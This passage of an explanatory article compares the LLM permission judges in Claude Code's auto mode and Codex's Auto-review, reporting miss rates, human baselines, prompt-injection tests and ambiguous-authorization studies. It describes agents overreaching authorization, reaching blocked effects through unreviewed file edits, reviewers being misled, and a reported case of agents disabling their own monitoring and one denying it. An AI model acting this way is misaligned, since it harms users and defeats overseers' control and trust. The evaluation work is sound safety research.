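Anthropic also tried showing the judge the agent's prose and the tool results, which made it worse at catching overreach. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and that the agent's framing influenced the verdict. Showing only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the judge blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either comparison. Sending the action to the judge in a separate request should also weaken self-attribution bias, as long as the tool calls don't appear as the judge's own earlier turns.

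According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the judge reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up without changing anything. The judge can therefore check, for example, where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written to influence it.

Anthropic has since given its judge some facts that don't depend on the agent's account. For example, before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether any exists and gives the judge the result.

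*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approver that also reads a short report of a command's effects. In two cases, auto mode allowed the exact command the user had requested. One was a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other was a database update that also deleted three tables. The new approver blocked both because the report showed the damage, which was not visible in the commands themselves. Adding the report raised the cost from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

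### What follows a denial

Neither system normally ends the session when the judge blocks an action. The agent is told about the block, usually with a reason, and has instructions to find a safer approach and not to work around the decision. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the agent also gets further attempts. If the judge misses 17% of the actions it should block and attempts are independent, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time.

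Both companies therefore limit how many denials an agent can receive. Auto mode returns to asking the user after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto-review interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. An approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so the 20-per-session and 10-in-50 limits matter for an agent that mixes forbidden actions with ordinary ones.

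Auto mode's limits restrict the agent less in automated runs, where there may be nobody to ask. In Anthropic's original description, Claude Code ended the run when it reached a limit. Anthropic's November documentation says that the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working, so the agent can continue to submit actions until the run ends.

Users can also overrule a denial. In Codex, the user's approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

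### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

Anthropic first tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real overreach | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through roughly one in nine of the real overreaching actions that the first stage had stopped.

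The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set is also likely to be easier than real use, since it contains only cases that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and so leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and choose what the judge sees, which may have made the result look better than it would on new cases.

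In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it sometimes treated a request such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the judge's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

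Later in 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that the judge missed, and Anthropic gave the judge more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

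The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These include the attacks Anthropic had worked from, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence that the improvement generalises. Anthropic doesn't say whether false alarms rose, and it warns that the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

### People as the baseline

Whether an 11% or 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the judge replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

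| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review its approvals as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

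This is strong evidence against relying on people who click through dozens of requests, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the study, so we don't know how well the judge distinguishes actions it should block from those it should allow.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, a language model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

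### OpenAI's tests of Auto-review

Before release, OpenAI tested the reviewer, mostly on synthetic cases. It caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible deletions. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when injections attempting destructive deletions and tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

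In another test, the reviewer caught 96.1% of sessions with bad actions, but it only had to reject one action in a session for that to count, so it had several chances when a session contained several bad actions.

To measure false alarms, OpenAI took requests that its employees had approved and found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This test treats an employee's approval as the correct answer. If OpenAI's employees approve requests as readily as Claude Code's users do, some of those actions should not have run, and the test counts the reviewer's approval of them as correct.

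These results don't show which product is better, because Auto mode's 17% comes from real actions that somebody had objected to, while Auto-review's 9.7% comes from cases that OpenAI constructed.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there were almost no attacks that the judge needed to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.0% succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, which suggests that OpenAI's safeguards prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI changed Auto-review soon afterwards, which Anthropic notes could alter the results.

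### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The first independent test of auto mode gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches of a project, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out old files. Each request had a clear goal but left open which items the agent could act on or how much was at risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

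Some of the misses happened because auto mode never sent the action to the judge. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. The miss rate was 92.9% on the task of clearing out old files.

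Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode caught 27 overreaching actions and missed 115. Combined with the paper's percentages, these counts imply that 51 of the misses were edits the judge never saw and 64 were actions it approved. If the judge had reviewed the edits and missed them at the same rate as the other actions, the overall miss rate would still have been 70%.

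Of the actions it did review, it accepted 70% of the overreaching ones and 68% of the permitted ones, which is no better than chance. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their own requests were much more ambiguous than ordinary work.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's judge missed 13 of 24 overreaching actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. None of the judges blocked overreaching actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Each judge reviewed only its own agent's actions, so these rates can't be used to rank the products either.

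Yang and colleagues also found out why the judges failed. Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. One request was to delete old files for a range of tickets, and the answer key allowed only the user's own files. The request didn't mention that limit, and the judge approved the deletion of someone else's. The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and resubmitted the same actions:

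| Judge | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The judges could therefore apply most limits once they knew them. Stating the limits affected the agents even more. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an overreaching action.

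The requests only partly explain the mistaken approvals. Anthropic's own examples of what auto mode should block include deleting remote branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches", and under its instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised. By that standard, the judge should have blocked many of the actions it approved. But a judge that blocked every action with unclear permission would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

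A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On separate tasks where every action was permitted, false alarms rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

The verdicts also varied between runs. Claude Code's standard judge missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, so an action it blocks once may pass later.

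Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge the same actions with and without tool results. Under the original requests, tool results didn't reduce the average miss rate. Once the limits were stated, they cut it from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for cancelling jobs by number, where the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because only the tool results showed whose job it was. No tool result in this comparison contained hostile text, so the experiment measures how hiding tool results affects the miss rate, but not how well it protects the judge from such text.

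Codex had a different weakness. Even when the limits were stated, its judge approved 16 of the 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, though it blocked all 46 that it had rated as poorly authorised and high-risk. A judge that is allowed to approve unauthorised actions when the likely damage is small will let some overreach through even if it interprets the request correctly.

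The results come from one set of deliberately ambiguous tasks, and the researchers took the stated limits from the answer key. Real users will forget some limits and get others wrong. A limit can also disappear during a long session. Auto mode's judge rereads the conversation each time, but an instruction such as "don't push" may be gone if Claude Code has shortened the record to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

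### Limits that the companies state

Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and shouldn't replace careful human review of changes to critical systems. OpenAI says Auto-review offers no guarantee, and that its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Auto-review also checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't stop harm an agent does inside the sandbox.

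Neither company designed its judge mainly to withstand deliberate deception by the agent. Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, and said at launch that it hadn't seen Claude pursue goals of its own in practice. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review should not count as protection against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

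Both companies suggest adding monitors that read an agent's reasoning, since these may catch a harmful plan even when each action looks innocent. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how AISI reported in December that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.
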